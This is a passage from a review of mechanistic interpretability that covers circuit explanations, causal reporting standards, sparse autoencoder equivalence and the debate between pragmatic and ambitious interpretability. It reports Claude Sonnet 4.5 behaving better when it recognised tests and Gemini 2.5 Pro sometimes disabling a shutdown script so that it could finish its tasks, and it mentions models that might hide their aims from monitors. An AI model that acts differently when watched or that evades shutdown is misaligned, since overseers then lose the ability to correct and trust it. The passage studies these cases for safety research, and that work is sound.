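The score is zero if $E$ treats the observations as unrelated. Suppose that, under $E$, two tasks share a head, and damaging it is equally likely to harm both tasks or neither. The probability of harm to each task is ½, and the probability of harm to both is also ½. If both are harmed, the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is ½ divided by ¼, so the score is one bit. Merullo and colleagues' evidence that two tasks share most of their heads is a step towards explanations of this kind.

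Simplicity is another neglected virtue. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary components, but the explanation of what its heads do can still be complicated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make them fit the data worse, or make them more complicated without improving the fit enough to justify it. The claim that a head suppresses repeated names, with some unspecified exceptions, is easy to vary because one can add another exception after every failed test.

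The method they consider most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation should allow a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof or both. For the model that reads two digits, running all 100 pairs would prove its exact accuracy. If the MLP compares an exact odd-or-even signal for each digit, we could instead check that signal for the ten possible digits in each position, then check the four combinations of odd and even, which takes only 24 checks. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

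Unification and general laws are reasonable grounds for choosing between explanations, but requiring them of every explanation seems too strict. A network could contain a circuit unlike anything else in it, and a correct description of that circuit would still explain the behaviour it produces.

### Definitions and reporting standards from 2026

Several groups have proposed ways to make claims about circuits easier to check. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a practice from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion. They ask authors to do five things:

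- say whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy for singling out the proposed cause;
- list the assumptions behind it;
- test at least one of them;
- explain how the conclusion would change if they failed.

The assumptions behind activation patching include that the chosen components cover every causal route, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Stating the assumption about dormant routes would have pointed readers to the problem that Makelov and colleagues later demonstrated.

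Lin and Liu summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification." A faithfulness score measures what happened after an intervention, but even when the score is high, attributing the result to one particular mechanism requires further assumptions. None of the ten papers they examined had a section devoted to these assumptions. They chose these papers by hand, and a follow-up with 30 papers relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, so the audit can't show how common the omission is.

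Barez and colleagues propose a broader protocol. Researchers would report whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and whether it holds when the random seed, settings or wording change. They would also test whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. Specificity is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others, so a head that damages all of them would score low.

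The last part of the protocol measures whether people understand the explanation:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{without}).$$

If people predict the model's answers correctly 65% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. Measuring utility comes closer than measuring faithfulness to testing whether a circuit explains anything, and the three edges in the example above would probably score near zero. But a false explanation could also help people predict the model's answers in ordinary cases, so interventions are still needed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are expensive and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary.

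*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) addresses one part of the problem by formally defining when a sparse autoencoder or transcoder is equivalent to the activations or MLP it replaces. The replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the original at a layer if, for every input in a specified set, no coordinate of their outputs differs by more than $\delta$. The set contains activations from sentences with words swapped for synonyms, and everything between those activations. Verification software proves an upper limit on $\delta$ for the whole set, a guarantee that an average error over test sentences doesn't provide.

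They replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Averaged over layers, the overlap in the worst cases they found ranged from 37% to 79% of the combined features, depending on the model and type of replacement. Some of this instability comes from the underlying models, because 21% of these small changes also altered the model's predicted next token in the main experiment. Training a GPT-2 autoencoder to satisfy the definition reduced the proven limit on $\delta$ by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The guarantee covers one layer at a time and concerns only how close the outputs are, so a replacement could still produce similar outputs by a different computation.

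Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. They want guidelines that researchers keep revising, along with a shared record of replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers.

### When the full standard is worth meeting

Meeting these requirements takes a lot of work, and researchers disagree about when it is worthwhile. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained why it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems in today's models that stand in for safety problems in future ones. It starts with the simplest methods and tries complicated ones only if those fail.

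Its leading example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers found a problem the tests had missed, although they understood little of the mechanism.

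In a second example, Google DeepMind's team did not need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

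The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 reducing the error in how they reconstruct activations, without knowing how low the error needed to be. It learned more from practical tests, where it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

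Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the weight-sparse models, defended the opposite position days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of his own views, not OpenAI's. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding a model's internals to using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly and can expose several false assumptions at once. Seeing the internals matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were hiding its aims. Gao also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

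The Sonnet example also supports his argument. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that the steering vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover, though the team doubts this. Comparisons with other vectors could make this explanation less plausible, but knowing which components use the vector, and how, would address the question more directly.

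Joshi and colleagues make a related objection to relying on proxy tasks. They argue that success on a proxy is informative about future models only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the same failure of autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data, but conclude that the training data didn't determine which features should generalise. The detail they require depends on the purpose. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from neighbouring knowledge.

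The best evidence for the ambitious programme is its progress so far. Gao points to the circuits in weight-sparse models, which are often simple enough to understand in a day, but he admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. One commenter objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair and negative heads make even approximate explanations fragile. Another replied that training or selecting models against a simple warning signal favours models that hide it, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

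The pragmatic side has had more practical successes so far, while the argument for mechanisms is strongest where behaviour can't settle the question. The two sides also overlap. Google DeepMind's team accepts predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task when the goal is understanding, and a circuit-level explanation also has to predict such results.

The team says it would change its mind if a complex method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, verifiably helped on an important task. It also says foundational research makes more sense for people who expect future AI to be very different from today's language models. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, so someone confident of having longer would feel less urgency.

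Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, but he gives no condition for abandoning the ambitious programme. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), could serve as a test. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers had tried and failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters.

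ARC defines an explanation of a trained model as an estimate of its loss derived from its mechanism. The usual way to estimate loss is to run the model on random inputs and average the results. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes that researchers should be able to produce an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation, without sampling any inputs. Repeated failure on small networks would be a strong reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large language model, but success would not show that the methods could scale.
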